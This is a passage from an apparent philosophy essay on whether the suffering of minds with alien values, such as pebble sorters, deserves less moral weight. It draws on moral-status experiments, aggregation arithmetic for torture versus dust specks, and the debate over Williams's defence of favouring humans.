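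Another of the studies tested whether people think the right choice depends on who is choosing, as similarity weighting implies. A human or an Atlan could save one of two individuals, and all three had equally advanced minds. Among participants who judged the human rescuer, 56 per cent thought the rescuer should save a human over an Atlan. Among those who judged the Atlan rescuer, 40 per cent thought the rescuer should save another Atlan over a human, 46 per cent wanted it to toss a coin, and 14 per cent thought it should save the human. When a human had to choose between an Atlan and a member of another alien species, 95 per cent recommended tossing a coin.

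Many participants, then, would let each species favour its own. Caviola and colleagues compare this to family loyalty, since parents can put their own children first without believing that other children matter less. If participants reasoned this way, they thought the human rescuer had a special duty to humans and left the Atlan's *w* at 1.

### Ten aliens against eleven

Mazor, Risoli and colleagues, in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, measured the size of such preferences. Over three experiments, 652 English-speaking adults read about pairs of alien species that were almost identical. In one pair, for example, one species had DNA made of the same building blocks as ours and the other had completely different ones. A fire trapped ten aliens of one species and a varying number of the other, and the participant could save only one group. If a participant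 saved the ten, the other group had one more alien for the next participant. Otherwise it had one fewer. After enough participants, the number settled around the point where the two groups counted equally.

In the second experiment, it took about 12.2 aliens with unfamiliar DNA to balance ten with the human building blocks, a weight of 0.82 each. For yellow blood instead of red, the number was 10.9, a weight of 0.92, and for five limbs instead of two it was almost exactly ten. Mental differences could matter more. It took 16.2 aliens that couldn't distinguish similar shades of red to balance ten that could. A larger, preregistered experiment confirmed most of these effects, including those of DNA and blood colour.

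These weights may partly reflect doubts about consciousness, because participants also rated the aliens with human-like biology as more conscious. This difference came mainly from participants who chose to save those aliens, while those who saved the other group saw no difference in consciousness. Participants seem to have treated similarity as evidence of consciousness, but they might also have chosen first and adjusted their ratings to fit.

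Mazor and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with 502 people that comes very close to the test. Three alien species differed only in the colour of their blood. Half the participants learned that all three were equally conscious and experienced the world in exactly the same way, while the other half learned only that their blood was equally warm. The fire had trapped ten red-blooded, ten yellow-blooded and eleven green-blooded aliens.

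People do not seem to favour red blood only because they take it as a sign of consciousness, since the preference persisted in the group that learned the aliens were equally conscious. In that group, 29 people saved the red-blooded aliens and four saved the yellow-blooded ones. In the other group, 23 saved the red-blooded aliens. The small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

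The other 218 people in the equal-consciousness group saved the eleven with green blood. A person who prefers to save ten red-blooded aliens over eleven green-blooded ones must give each green-blooded alien less than 10/11, or about 0.91, of the weight of a red-blooded one. Only 12 per cent of the group did so. A few people seem to discount for dissimilarity even when experience is equal, but most people in this experiment did not discount by as much as a tenth. Blood colour is a trivial difference, though, and a pebble sorter's values might have a much larger effect.

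### Experiments on a being's values

The closest test of moral similarity seems to be an experiment on how people judge dangerous animals. In *Cruel nature*, Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) studied whether a harmful or benevolent disposition affects the moral standing people give an animal. They found that harmfulness lowered it, independently of the animal's intelligence and capacity for pain and pleasure. The effect depended mainly on the animal's disposition rather than its ability to act on it.

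People may care less about a cruel creature because it wants things that most people abhor, which would be a response to its values. But Piazza and colleagues found that harmfulness reduced moral concern mainly because people were concerned about human welfare. If people are responding to danger, they shouldn't care less about the victims in the torture case, who are stipulated to be harmless.

*Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, which includes six studies, found a similar effect for harmful conduct. Participants judged harmful agents less worthy of moral standing, and this was associated with seeing them as having less agency, roughly the capacity to think and act for themselves. People might therefore care less about the psychopath in the table because of what he has done or because they see him as having less agency, both of which differ from caring less because his values are remote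 from their own.

None of these experiments varies a being's values while keeping its species, suffering and harmlessness the same. Mazor and colleagues' method could easily be adapted to do this. Participants would read about two alien species that have the same bodies and capacity for pain and never meet a human. One species cares most about its friends and children, and the other about heaps of the correct size. A fire would trap ten of the family-loving aliens, and the researchers would vary the number of trapped heap-builders until participants were equally inclined to save either group. If that number was close to ten, participants would not be discounting the heap-builders for their values. A second version should replace the fire with a painful but nonfatal disease, because participants might think a life spent stacking pebbles is less worth saving even if they think a heap-builder's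 pain is just as bad.

### What the causes of an intuition can show

Caviola and colleagues think psychology could weaken the case for putting humans first if it showed that people do so because of something philosophers agree is morally irrelevant. They don't claim that their results settle how much animals matter.

An argument for distrusting an intuition because of its cause needs two premises, that a certain feature causes the intuition and that this feature is morally irrelevant. An experiment can establish only the first. The second is easy to accept for blood colour, since hardly anyone would argue that red-blooded aliens deserve to be saved first. Anyone who finds that their sympathies follow blood colour therefore has good reason to distrust them. But people disagree about whether species is morally irrelevant, so showing that it drives the judgement doesn't refute anyone who thinks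 it should.

The same difficulty applies to facts about who has the intuition. *The moral standing of animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019) found that people differ widely in how far they assign moral worth by species, and that those who do it more also tend to have other prejudices. *Becoming speciesist* (Caviola and Wilks et al., 2025) cites evidence that children value animals more highly than adults do. These findings fit the view that favouring one's species is a learned prejudice. But adults also learn things that are true, and a few people could have good reasons for favouring their species even if doing so correlates with prejudice. The findings do weaken the claim that everybody just sees that humans come first, and so does the fact that many participants would toss a coin.

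These experiments are only indirect evidence about moral similarity, because they mostly changed bodies, species and mental abilities. Someone who feels that the sorter's torture matters less can do a rough test of whether its values are the reason, by imagining a human who cares more than anything about building heaps with a prime number of pebbles. If fifty years of torture would be just as bad for this person as for anyone else, and the sorter's torture still seems less bad, then the sorter's values can't be the reason.

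## Setting the weight and doing the sum

Someone who gives a sorter's agony less weight than a human's still has to decide how much less. That weight affects how many dust specks it takes to outweigh the torture.

### Four break-even numbers

The numbers here are only illustrative. A dust speck does 1 unit of harm and fifty years of torture does 100 million, whoever the victim is. The judge is human and gives humans a weight of 1 and pebble sorters a weight, *s*, of 0.01. The break-even number is the number of specks at which preventing them counts exactly as much as preventing the torture:

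break-even number = (weight of the torture victim × 100,000,000) ÷ (weight of each being that gets a speck × 1)

| Torture victim | Who gets the specks | Torture counts as | Each speck counts as | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter | Humans | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 million |
| Sorter | Sorters | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 100 million |
| Human | Humans | 100,000,000 | 1 | 100 million |
| Human | Sorters | 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 10 billion |

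When everyone affected is a sorter, the weight cancels out and the answer is the same as when everyone is human. The weight matters only when one kind of being suffers to spare the other.

Under equal consideration, all four numbers would be 100 million. So if a sorter faces the torture and humans face the specks, the two principles disagree only when there are between 1 million and 100 million specks. With 5 million, for example, a believer in equal consideration would prevent the torture, while the similarity weighter would prevent the specks. A sorter who applied the same discount to humans would accept the torture only to prevent more than 10 billion human specks, so it would disagree with the human judge over a much wider range.

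If harms add up, any positive weight permits the torture once there are enough specks, so we can't tell from a case with 3^^^3 of them whether someone discounts the sorter at all. The discount doesn't make humans safe either, because once more than 10 billion sorters face specks, the human judge has to let a human suffer fifty years of torture to spare them a moment's irritation.

At a weight of exactly zero, the torture counts for nothing, so one human speck would outweigh the torture of even a billion sorters. With a single victim, any positive weight below one in 100 million also favors preventing the speck, because the torture counts for less than one speck. But enough victims change the verdict. At a weight of one in a billion, each torture counts as a tenth of a speck, so it would be wrong to let eleven sorters suffer it to prevent one speck.

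The figure of 100 million is probably far too low. Fifty years contain about 1.6 billion seconds, so this figure makes a second of torture only about a sixteenth as bad as a speck. If each second were a thousand times as bad as a speck, all four break-even numbers would be about 16,000 times larger. But their ratios would stay the same, and the weight affects only the ratios.

### From similarity to weight

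To weigh beings other than the sorter, a similarity weighter needs a rule that turns any degree of similarity into a weight. Under the proportional rule, the weight equals the similarity. Another rule has a plateau and a cut-off, so everyone above some degree of similarity gets full weight and everyone else gets none. A third has a floor, so weight falls as similarity falls, but never below a minimum.

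The table gives the number of human specks needed to balance the torture of five victims under each rule. The similarity scores are invented, the cut-off is 0.5 and the floor is 0.2.

| Torture victim | Similarity | Proportional | Plateau with cut-off | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human much like the judge | 1 | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Alien just above the cut-off | 0.51 | 51 million | 100 million | 51 million |
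| Alien just below the cut-off | 0.49 | 49 million | 0 | 49 million |
| Pebble sorter | 0.01 | 1 million | 0 | 20 million |
| Paperclip maximizer | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0 | 20 million |

The proportional rule needs a very precise measure of similarity. A dog's values are plausibly closer to ours than a sorter's are, but it is hard to know what would make them fifty times closer. The plateau avoids most of this difficulty and lets the judge disagree with other humans without discounting their pain. But it treats the two aliens in the middle of the table completely differently, although they are almost the same. If the first alien fell below the cut-off after changing its mind about a few things, its torture would no longer outweigh a single speck. A supporter could make the weight fall gradually instead of all at once, or give beings below the cut-off a small weight instead of none.

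Brian Tomasik considered similar rules for brain size in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. One of them gives every organism a fixed amount plus an amount that grows with its brain. He doubted this rule because the fixed amount would make up nearly all of the total for very small creatures, so an insect and a bacterium would count almost equally. The floor in the table has the same effect on the sorter and the maximizer, but it's less odd there because these two victims suffer equally by stipulation, whereas a bacterium probably feels nothing. The main difficulty with a floor is that its supporters concede that suffering matters to some extent whoever the sufferer is, so they have to explain why the minimum is 0.2 and not 1.

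Tomasik found it more plausible that value grows with brain size but less than proportionally. If a being's weight were the square root of its similarity, the sorter's weight would be 0.1 and the maximizer's 0.01, and their break-even numbers would rise to 10 million and 1 million. Tomasik pointed out that under some very steep rules, a human with 0.00001 per cent more neurons than everyone else would outweigh all other humans combined. A very steep rule for similarity would come close to egoism, because the person judging is more similar to themselves than anyone else is.

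### Whether specks add up

The break-even numbers make sense only if specks can add up to a torture. Bentham's Bulldog argues that they can, by moving from torture to specks in small steps. Suppose one person is in 200-degree water, which is torture. Putting 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees would be worse, and putting 10,000 people in water at 199.98 degrees would be worse still. Eventually, an enormous number of people are in water that is only uncomfortable. If every step makes things worse, this last situation is worse than the first. Getting down to 110 degrees takes 9,000 steps and 10^18,000 people, which is still tiny compared with 3^^^3.

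The argument has two premises. One is that things get worse when a pain becomes very slightly milder and vastly more people suffer it. The other is transitivity, which means that a series of changes for the worse must leave things worse overall. Bentham's Bulldog defends transitivity partly with a money pump argument. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a penny for each trade around the circle and end up with their original option, three cents poorer.

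Most of his critics reject the first premise. One commenter argued that the brain sorts pain into a few distinct levels, from background noise to agony, and that no amount of pain at a lower level adds up to pain at a higher one. Others compared agony to a phase change, like water turning to steam. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, replied that a threshold would make an unlimited moral difference depend on a tiny physical one. If the threshold is where pain becomes unbearable, for example, the colour of the light in the room might determine whether a pain crosses it. The critics could answer that a real jump in how the pain feels is not a tiny difference. But burns come in many degrees, and it's hard to find a point where one burn is agony and a very slightly milder one is only an annoyance.

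A subtler reply does not need such a point. Perhaps a large enough group of tortures can outweigh any number of slightly milder ones, even though a single torture can't. The drawback is that whether replacing one torture with a billion slightly milder ones makes things worse may then depend on how many other people are suffering elsewhere, perhaps in a distant galaxy.

Ibrahim Dagher, whose comments Bentham's Bulldog discusses, accepts a similar cost. On his view, each additional speck matters less than the one before, and the total approaches a limit. One formula with this property is:

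badness of *N* specks = 10,000,000 × (1 − e^(−*N*/10,000,000))

The first speck counts as almost exactly 1, but the total for any number of specks stays below 10 million, so specks can never outweigh a human's torture, which counts as 100 million. Bentham's Bulldog objects that if tortures have a limit too, then with enough of them already happening, one more would matter less than a single speck would on its own. Combining the limit with similarity weighting creates another problem. At a weight of 0.01, the sorter's torture counts as 1 million, which about 1.05 million specks outweigh. A judge who thinks that no number of specks could justify a human's torture would therefore accept the sorter's to spare about 1.05 million people a speck each.

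Some people reject the sum altogether because nobody experiences the total. If a trillion people each have a speck in one eye, no one experiences a trillion specks. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, accept that each person's welfare matters separately but deny that this rules out comparisons. An art lover can value every painting in a collection for its own sake and still use one to smother a fire and save five others.

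Chappell and Meissner also set out an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose we should always give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute. In a community of just over a million people, we make this choice once for each person, and everyone gains a year. If we had given everybody else the extra minute each time, everyone would have gained about two years. So applying the principle repeatedly leaves everyone worse off. To show that it is also wrong when we apply it only once, they add the premise that the value of each choice doesn't depend on the others.

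Other arguments for adding up harms rely on risk. MacIver, in *Large scale utilitarianism and dust motes*, changed his mind about Yudkowsky's choice after imagining that each of *N* people could either get a speck or take a 1/*N* chance of torture. If everyone took the chance, one person would be tortured on average, as in the original choice. For a large enough *N*, the risk to each person is far smaller than risks people take every day to avoid minor inconveniences, so everyone should take it. Dagher disagreed, saying he would rather have a slightly worse speck for certain than take even a minuscule chance of torture. Bentham's Bulldog replied that by this reasoning it would be bad to eat ice cream if doing so raised the odds of torture by one in a googolplex.

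MacIver's argument works well when all the victims are human, but it does not apply to the sorter. The humans who escape the specks take no risk, because the victim is always the sorter. MacIver warned that in real choices like this, the people who suffer are often a particular group that others find convenient to persecute.

To include the sorter, we have to imagine people choosing before they know whether they will be the sorter or one of the humans. With 5 million humans, each person would have about one chance in 5 million of being the sorter. Choosing the torture would give each of them an expected harm of 20 units, while choosing the specks would give each a near-certain harm of 1. They would choose the specks, but a judge who gives the sorter a weight of 0.01 would choose the torture. So this argument for adding up harms is also an argument against the discount. A similarity weighter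 could refuse to choose this way, because it requires them to ignore who they are.

Many people's certainty that no number of specks could outweigh torture may be weak evidence, because people judge large numbers poorly. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people will pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. For the same reason, specks are a poor way to find out what weight someone gives the sorter. The two principles disagree only between 1 million and 100 million specks, and few people can feel the difference between those numbers. Comparing equal harms is more reliable, as in the choice between ten humans and twenty sorters. With a weight of 0.01, torturing one human is as bad as torturing 100 sorters, and the judge doesn't need to know how many specks would equal either harm.

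### Partial aggregation

Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, starts with two choices. In the first, we can save either one person from death or a larger number from paralysis. In the second, the larger number face only a mild headache. Many people would let the one person die to prevent enough cases of paralysis, but not to prevent headaches, no matter how many. Partial aggregation, which Tomlin calls limited aggregation, is an attempt to explain both answers. On this view, many smaller harms can together outweigh the greatest harm at stake only if each is large enough compared with it. T. M. Scanlon described such harms as "relevant" to each other.

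In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) developed a precise version. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help, and the claim is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim it competes with. We should then add up the strengths of the counted claims that each option would satisfy, and choose the option with the highest total.

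Suppose that a harm must be at least one thousandth of the greatest harm at stake. Against a human's torture, it must then reach 100,000 units, and a speck falls far short. For a sorter, the result depends on the weight, if we apply the weight first and the bar afterwards:

| Sorter's weight | Torture counts as | Smallest harm that competes | Break-even number of human specks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000,000 | 100,000 | None |
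| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.00002 | 2,000 | 2 | None |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |

At a weight of 0.01, specks can no more justify torturing the sorter than torturing a human. When the weight falls from 0.00002 to 0.00001, this protection disappears, and just over 1,000 specks are enough to justify torturing the sorter for fifty years. At 0.000001, the specks easily outweigh the sorter's torture, though they could never outweigh a human's.

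The bar also makes a low weight much harsher when a human faces the same torture. At any weight below 0.001, a sorter's fifty years of torture counts for less than 100,000 units, so it does not compete with a human's. The judge would then have to save one human rather than any number of sorters, just as if the sorters' weight were zero.

A similarity weighter can avoid both results by applying the bar before the weight. The weighter would first compare how bad a speck and torture are for the beings who suffer them, and no weight could then make specks compete. Eggel and Martin take this approach to animals in *Limited aggregation for resolving human-wildlife conflicts*. They assume for the sake of argument that animals matter less than humans, but they still hold that trivial human interests never add up to outweigh an animal's serious ones, so people may not hunt foxes for fun, however many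 enjoy it. The lower weight matters only when the interests are comparable. If a disease threatens the lives of both humans and animals, the humans have priority when the numbers are similar, but may not if the animals outnumber them by a thousand to one.

Applying the bar first also fits the reasons for having one. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, connects the bar with sympathy. It is hard to sympathize with someone who would have another being tortured to avoid a speck, and the request is no more reasonable when the victim cares about sorting pebbles. Anyone who thinks a sorter's torture is no worse than 100 specks would have to state that view openly rather than derive it from the sum.

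Partial aggregation has problems too, because its recommendations can form a circle. In Eggel and Martin's example, it recommends preventing 1,000 broken legs over one case of paralysis, and a million migraines over the 1,000 broken legs, but the one case of paralysis over the million migraines. Tomlin thinks that such a circle is tolerable in a theory about whom to help, but much harder to accept in a theory about which outcome is worse, and the formula for total badness is a theory of the second kind. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with the circle fails.

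Tomlin's own objection concerns groups whose members face different harms. Suppose one person is dying and ten others face severe impairment, and the ten have priority. Ten people who face mild impairment then join each side. If mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death, the people who join the dying person count because their harms are weighed against severe impairments, while those who join the other group don't count because their harms are weighed against a death. Adding the same harms to both sides therefore strengthens only the dying person's side.

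Giving priority to the worse off may be a simpler explanation of why specks seem unable to outweigh torture. Chappell and Meissner discuss Scanlon's case of a man in severe pain in a television transmitter room, where helping him would interrupt a football match that a great many people are watching. Parfit suggested that we should help him because he is much worse off than the viewers, and benefits to the worse off matter more. This priority still allows enough small harms to outweigh a large one. It also counteracts the similarity discount. If being tortured multiplied the importance of a victim's harm by 100, the break-even number for a sorter with a weight of 0.01 would return to 100 million, although the number for a human would rise to 10 billion.

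### Averaging uncertain weights

A judge may be unsure which weight is right. Suppose they think *s* is equally likely to be 1 or 0.01. The obvious solution is to take the average, 0.505, so that a sorter counts for about half as much as a human.

But the judge could just as well measure everything in sorters. A human is then worth either 1 sorter or 100 sorters, which averages 50.5, so a sorter is worth about 0.02 of a human. The judge's beliefs are the same, but the sorter's weight is about 25 times smaller. If 10 million humans face specks, the judge who averages in human units counts the torture as 50.5 million and the specks as 10 million, and saves the sorter. The judge who averages in sorter units counts the torture as 100 million and the specks as 505 million, and lets the torture happen.

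This resembles a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. Someone who has picked one may reason that the other is equally likely to hold half as much or twice as much, which averages 1.25 times what they have, so they should switch. After switching, they could reason the same way and switch back. *Multiplier Arguments are often flawed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that this kind of averaging favours whichever thing is not used as the unit, and that the bias grows with the uncertainty. If the judge's lower guess were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the average in human units would barely change, but the average in sorter units would make a sorter worth only about 0.0002 of a human.

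Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering applies the puzzle to moral weights. He imagines a choice between helping one human and helping two elephants, each with a quarter as many neurons as the human. He is unsure whether to weight by neurons or count every individual equally. The two elephants together are worth half a human on the first view and two humans on the second, and averaging these values favours the elephants. The same averaging favours the human if value is measured in elephants instead.

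Tomasik thinks the problem has a solution when the uncertainty is about facts. If we don't know how much pleasure an elephant feels, we can calculate the expected amount on one scale. This is why we could multiply the sorter's torture by a 10 per cent chance that sorters feel anything earlier in this report. Uncertainty about moral weight is different, because each theory has its own scale. We could multiply every value in one theory by 1,000 without changing what it recommends, but that theory would then dominate the average. He concludes there is no correct way to average the two theories.

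St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, argues for keeping the human value fixed. We know how bad suffering is from our own case, and how bad it seems to us doesn't change when we learn how many neurons we have. We don't know how far other animals have something similar, which is a question of fact. Measuring in human units also works better when an animal might have no weight at all. If a sorter's weight might be zero, a human might be worth infinitely many sorters, and the average in sorter units is useless. Although this method uses humans as the standard, it tends to give other animals more weight than measuring in animal units would.

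This is a good answer to many questions about chickens, but it doesn't settle the question about the sorter. By stipulation, the sorter's agony is as bad for it as a human's would be, so there is nothing left to discover about its experience, and the judge is unsure only about *w*. The judge might still prefer human units because both theories agree about how much a human's torture matters and disagree only about the sorter's. But a sorter with the same doubts about humans could use the same reasoning to fix the value of sorters, and would give humans a weight of 0.505. St. Jules accepts that judges of different kinds may disagree in this way and considers it no worse than other moral disagreements.

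A geometric mean would at least give the same answer in both units. The square root of 1 × 0.01 is 0.1, and the square root of 1 × 100 is 10, so a sorter is worth a tenth of a human either way. But consistency alone is a weak reason for choosing the geometric mean, and if one of the possible weights is zero, the mean is zero no matter how unlikely that weight is.

Tomasik prefers not to average. He imagines a parliament in his head, in which each theory has a faction and the factions bargain over what to do. The factions can't split a single torture between them, but over many choices each could give way where it has less at stake. The factions for *s* = 1 and *s* = 0.01 would both save the sorter if there were fewer than 1 million human specks, and both let the torture happen if there were more than 100 million. They would need to bargain only over the cases in between.

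## Whether human values justify favouring minds like ours

By stipulation, a tortured pebble sorter suffers as much as a tortured human, so a judge who gives its agony a weight of 0.01 needs a reason for the difference. One possible reason is that morality is a human creation. No law of physics forbids torture, and nobody has found a moral code that every possible mind would have to accept. If humans developed moral standards to suit human lives, it may seem natural for those standards to favour humans, or at least beings that care about the same things.

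### A standard held by humans and a standard about humans

LessWrong commenters discussing pebble sorters call an act "h-right" if it is right by human standards and "p-right" if it is right by the sorters' standards. Hunger is p-irrelevant unless it affects the sorting of pebbles, and scattering a correct heap is p-wrong even to relieve someone's suffering. By human standards, suffering matters in itself and heaps matter only for their effects. A human who calls torture wrong and a sorter who calls a heap of 91 wrong do not contradict each other, because they are talking about different properties.

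None of this supports giving less moral weight to minds unlike ours. One commenter's example of an h-wrong act (one that is wrong by human standards) is torturing an agent to keep a heap from being scattered, and the example holds whether the agent is a human or a sorter. A human standard can protect a sorter that does not share it, just as it protects newborn babies, who have no moral standards at all.

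The argument from human values is mistaken because a standard held by humans need not be about humans. A human can hold that "equal pains count equally" or that "human pain counts a hundred times as much as a sorter's", so knowing that morality comes from humans doesn't help us choose between them. We have to look at what human standards contain, and they are mixed. Many countries punish cruelty to animals but allow factory farming. In the experiments described earlier, most people put humans before chimpanzees, but many would toss a coin between a human and an intelligent alien.

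Another commenter proposed that human morality approximates truths about well-being and cooperation among agents, as human counting approximates truths about numbers. Someone who recites random numbers while sheep walk into a fold is not counting, and a sorter building heaps is not doing morality on this view. The commenter later decided that this was not Yudkowsky's point. If the proposal were true, it would support moral concern for the sorter, which is an agent whose life can go well or badly. Others replied that a paperclip maximizer would never agree that well-being is good in itself. They are probably right, but the maximizer's opinion does not determine whether torturing it is wrong.

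### When the weight is simply one of a person's values

A subjectivist, who thinks moral judgements ultimately rest on a person's own values, has a simpler defence. They might say, "I do care about a sorter's pain, but only a hundredth as much as I care about a human's." The subjectivist need not be mistaken about sorters, and no argument from neutral premises can refute this position.

A LessWrong commenter who took this position about animals compared the disagreement to one between people with different axioms. Logic can't settle which axiom is correct. At most, one person can describe the society that each axiom would produce and hope that the other finds one of them repellent. His opponent replied that arguments do change people's values, and that many readers came to care about animals because of Singer's book *Animal Liberation*. An argument can show people that their deepest convictions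 have implications they did not expect.

This kind of argument can be applied to the sorter. Suppose that the judge takes up pebble sorting and comes to love it so much that the sorter's similarity rises from 0.01 to 0.3. The harms are unchanged, but under the proportional rule the number of human specks needed to balance the torture rises from 1 million to 30 million. If the judge finds it absurd that their new hobby makes the sorter's agony thirty times worse, then similarity to themselves is not what they value.

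The judge could reply that a being's moral weight depends on the values the judge holds now, such as friendship and fairness, even if the judge later comes to care about other things. This avoids the absurdity, but it makes a being's weight depend on whether it has those particular values, and the judge has to explain why a burn matters more when the being who suffers it cares about friendship.

Some people may accept all these consequences, in which case no argument from their own values will change their minds. But someone who cares half as much about aliens with yellow blood could defend that discount in the same way. The subjectivist's reply explains how a person can hold the view without making a factual error, though it gives nobody else a reason to share it.

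### Williams on loyalty to humanity

Loyalty to one's own kind is a reason that other people might share. In *The Human Prejudice*, the moral philosopher Bernard Williams (2008) defends this loyalty without claiming that humans have any special importance in the universe. He thinks the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important. In his view, people who put humans first are only expressing that humans matter more to us, which is unsurprising because we are human.

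Critics of speciesism, the view that human interests matter more than the equal interests of other species, object that "she's human" is no better a reason than "he's white." Williams replies that people use the two phrases differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they usually made further claims about intelligence or character, which were false and helped keep the racist system going. People who hurry to rescue humans from a burning building need no such claim about what makes humans special.

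Singer holds that killing a person is especially serious because of mental powers such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why these properties should matter morally if being human does not, since we value both. He thinks it would not help to insist that it is simply better for the world to contain rational beings, because anyone who says this is imagining that our properties are "being cheered on by the universe."

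To show that loyalty to humanity makes sense, Williams imagines an alien invasion. The aliens are benevolent, reasonable, moderately good-looking and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's species or culture is destructive, so they plan to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity." Williams compares the resisters to an ethnic group that refuses to let a more powerful group absorb it. He thinks we already have this loyalty to our species but seldom have to name it, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to a loyalty of its own.

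Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu. Savulescu argues that racists could also treat race as a basic reason and offer no further justification. He considers species membership arbitrary because it depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He says we would probably not be very bothered to discover that half the human population was made of silicon. Grau answers that Williams was describing how prejudices have worked, not how they must work, and that the everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics. The silicon people would still be human in that sense.

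These replies clarify what Williams meant, but they do not remove the worry about prejudice. A racist who gave up every false claim about intelligence and just said "he's one of us" would be reasoning as Williams describes, and would be no less racist. Williams accepts that the difference between racism and favouring humans does not prove that favouring humans is innocent. Defenders of loyalty to humans still have to explain why this group deserves it when other groups do not.

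Savulescu and Williams also disagree about what a reason is. Savulescu thinks the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care. Williams thinks a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motivations could lead them to do it. As Grau points out, settling this dispute would not settle whether favouring humans is justified. If there are reasons that don't depend on our motivations, one of them might be a reason to care about humanity. Patrone (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*.

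The critics differ over the invasion. Savulescu says that self-interest could justify resistance even where morality required us to give way. Grau thinks this changes the subject, because Williams wanted to know whether an impartial morality could justify resistance. Singer thinks that if a fair-minded and well-informed judge concluded that removing our species was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject our tribal instincts and agree. Singer considers this a hard truth, but Williams would take it as a reason to doubt Singer's theory. Grau doubts that argument will ever fully reconcile people with such different outlooks.

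### From siding with humans to discounting a stranger's agony

Someone can side with the resisters and still think the sorter's torture matters as much as a human's. The invaders want to change what human beings are, whereas the sorter wants nothing from us, and preventing its torture would only require each human to bear a speck. Williams separates self-defence from judgements about what the attacker is owed. He quotes the philosopher Max Stirner, who said that a tiger attacking him is in the right and that he is also in the right to strike it down. A person can fight a tiger without thinking that tigers feel less or that their pain is unimportant.

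Williams's example is also a poor illustration of concern based on moral similarity. His aliens are kind, reasonable and good at keeping the peace, so their values are much closer to ours than a pebble sorter's are, and someone who weights welfare by similarity of values should give theirs considerable weight. The resisters oppose the aliens for the sake of humanity, which includes psychopaths and would include a human who cared only about heaps. Loyalty to a species differs from a preference for beings with similar values, and the two lead to different conclusions when a human has very different values from ours or an alien has similar ones.

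Loyalty usually affects whom we should help without changing how bad each harm is, as when parents put their own children first. Even if loyalty to humans multiplied the weight of every human harm by 5, the break-even number for the sorter's torture would fall only from 100 million specks to 20 million. A weight of 0.01 requires a factor of 100, and nothing in Williams's argument supports a figure that high. Grau explicitly leaves open when being human should count and how much. He also finds the moral arguments against factory farming convincing and does not want his view to excuse animal suffering.

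Loyalty is also more plausible as a permission than as a duty. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, imagines a Martian who would rather save ten ordinary humans than one Martian with dementia. It would be strange to tell the Martian that morality requires it to set aside its impartial sympathies and save its own kind. By the same reasoning, a human who wants to spare the sorter, even if 5 million humans get specks instead, should be free to do so. But a similarity weighter who gives the sorter a weight of 0.01 must say that this human brings about the worse outcome.

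Williams also argues against the ideal of impartiality itself. Some utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and takes it all on equally. Williams concludes that this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone guided by it would want to annihilate the planet. He therefore thinks we can stay sane only because we are unable to care equally about all suffering. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would take on the world's happiness too. Grau doubts that this would be much consolation, and compares the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one child.

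Whoever is right about the observer, choosing between the torture and the specks requires the judge to compare two harms, not to feel all the suffering in the world. A nurse makes a similar comparison when deciding which of two patients to treat first, and can treat a stranger's pain as equal to a friend's without feeling it as vividly. Williams also thinks we have reason to extend our sympathies to other animals, and he cites a dictionary definition of "humane" that includes tenderness towards them. If he is right that this is already a human disposition, then human nature gives us at least as much reason to protect the sorter as to discount it.

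### Humans who fall outside the favoured group

Arneson thinks that if intelligent aliens looked like green slime but resembled humans in the respects that matter morally, their species would be no excuse for denying them respectful treatment. A similarity weighter who goes by values can agree, and would judge the aliens by what they care about. This avoids basing the weight on species alone, but a familiar objection is that whatever mental feature we choose to explain why humans count for more, some humans have less of it than some animals. Singer has made this argument about intelligence, and Arneson traces it to Jeremy Bentham, who observed that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby.

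Humans and animals overlap in their values as well. A newborn wants milk and warmth, as a puppy does, and has no view about fairness. Someone with advanced dementia may have lost the commitments that once guided their life. If moral weight depends on an individual's own values, both count for less than the adults around them, and a loyal dog might count for more than either. Counting potential values would give the baby more weight but not the person with dementia.

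The best reply is to judge individuals by what is typical of their kind. The baby and the person with dementia are human, and humans typically care about friends, fairness and freedom from pain. In 1983, the philosopher Robert Nozick applied similar reasoning to intelligence, arguing that a human with a severe cognitive disability should be treated as a human, even if their mental life is no richer than another mammal's. He thought that philosophers lacked a theory of why species membership matters mainly because few had tried to develop one. Some fifteen years later, Arneson found that philosophers had made very little progress on such a theory.

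The reply protects every human, but it bases the discount on species membership rather than moral similarity, so the judge has to defend speciesism after all. Judged by its kind, a sorter that grew up among humans, finds heaps boring and would give its life for its friends has a weight of 0.01, while a human who loves nothing but heaps has a weight of 1.

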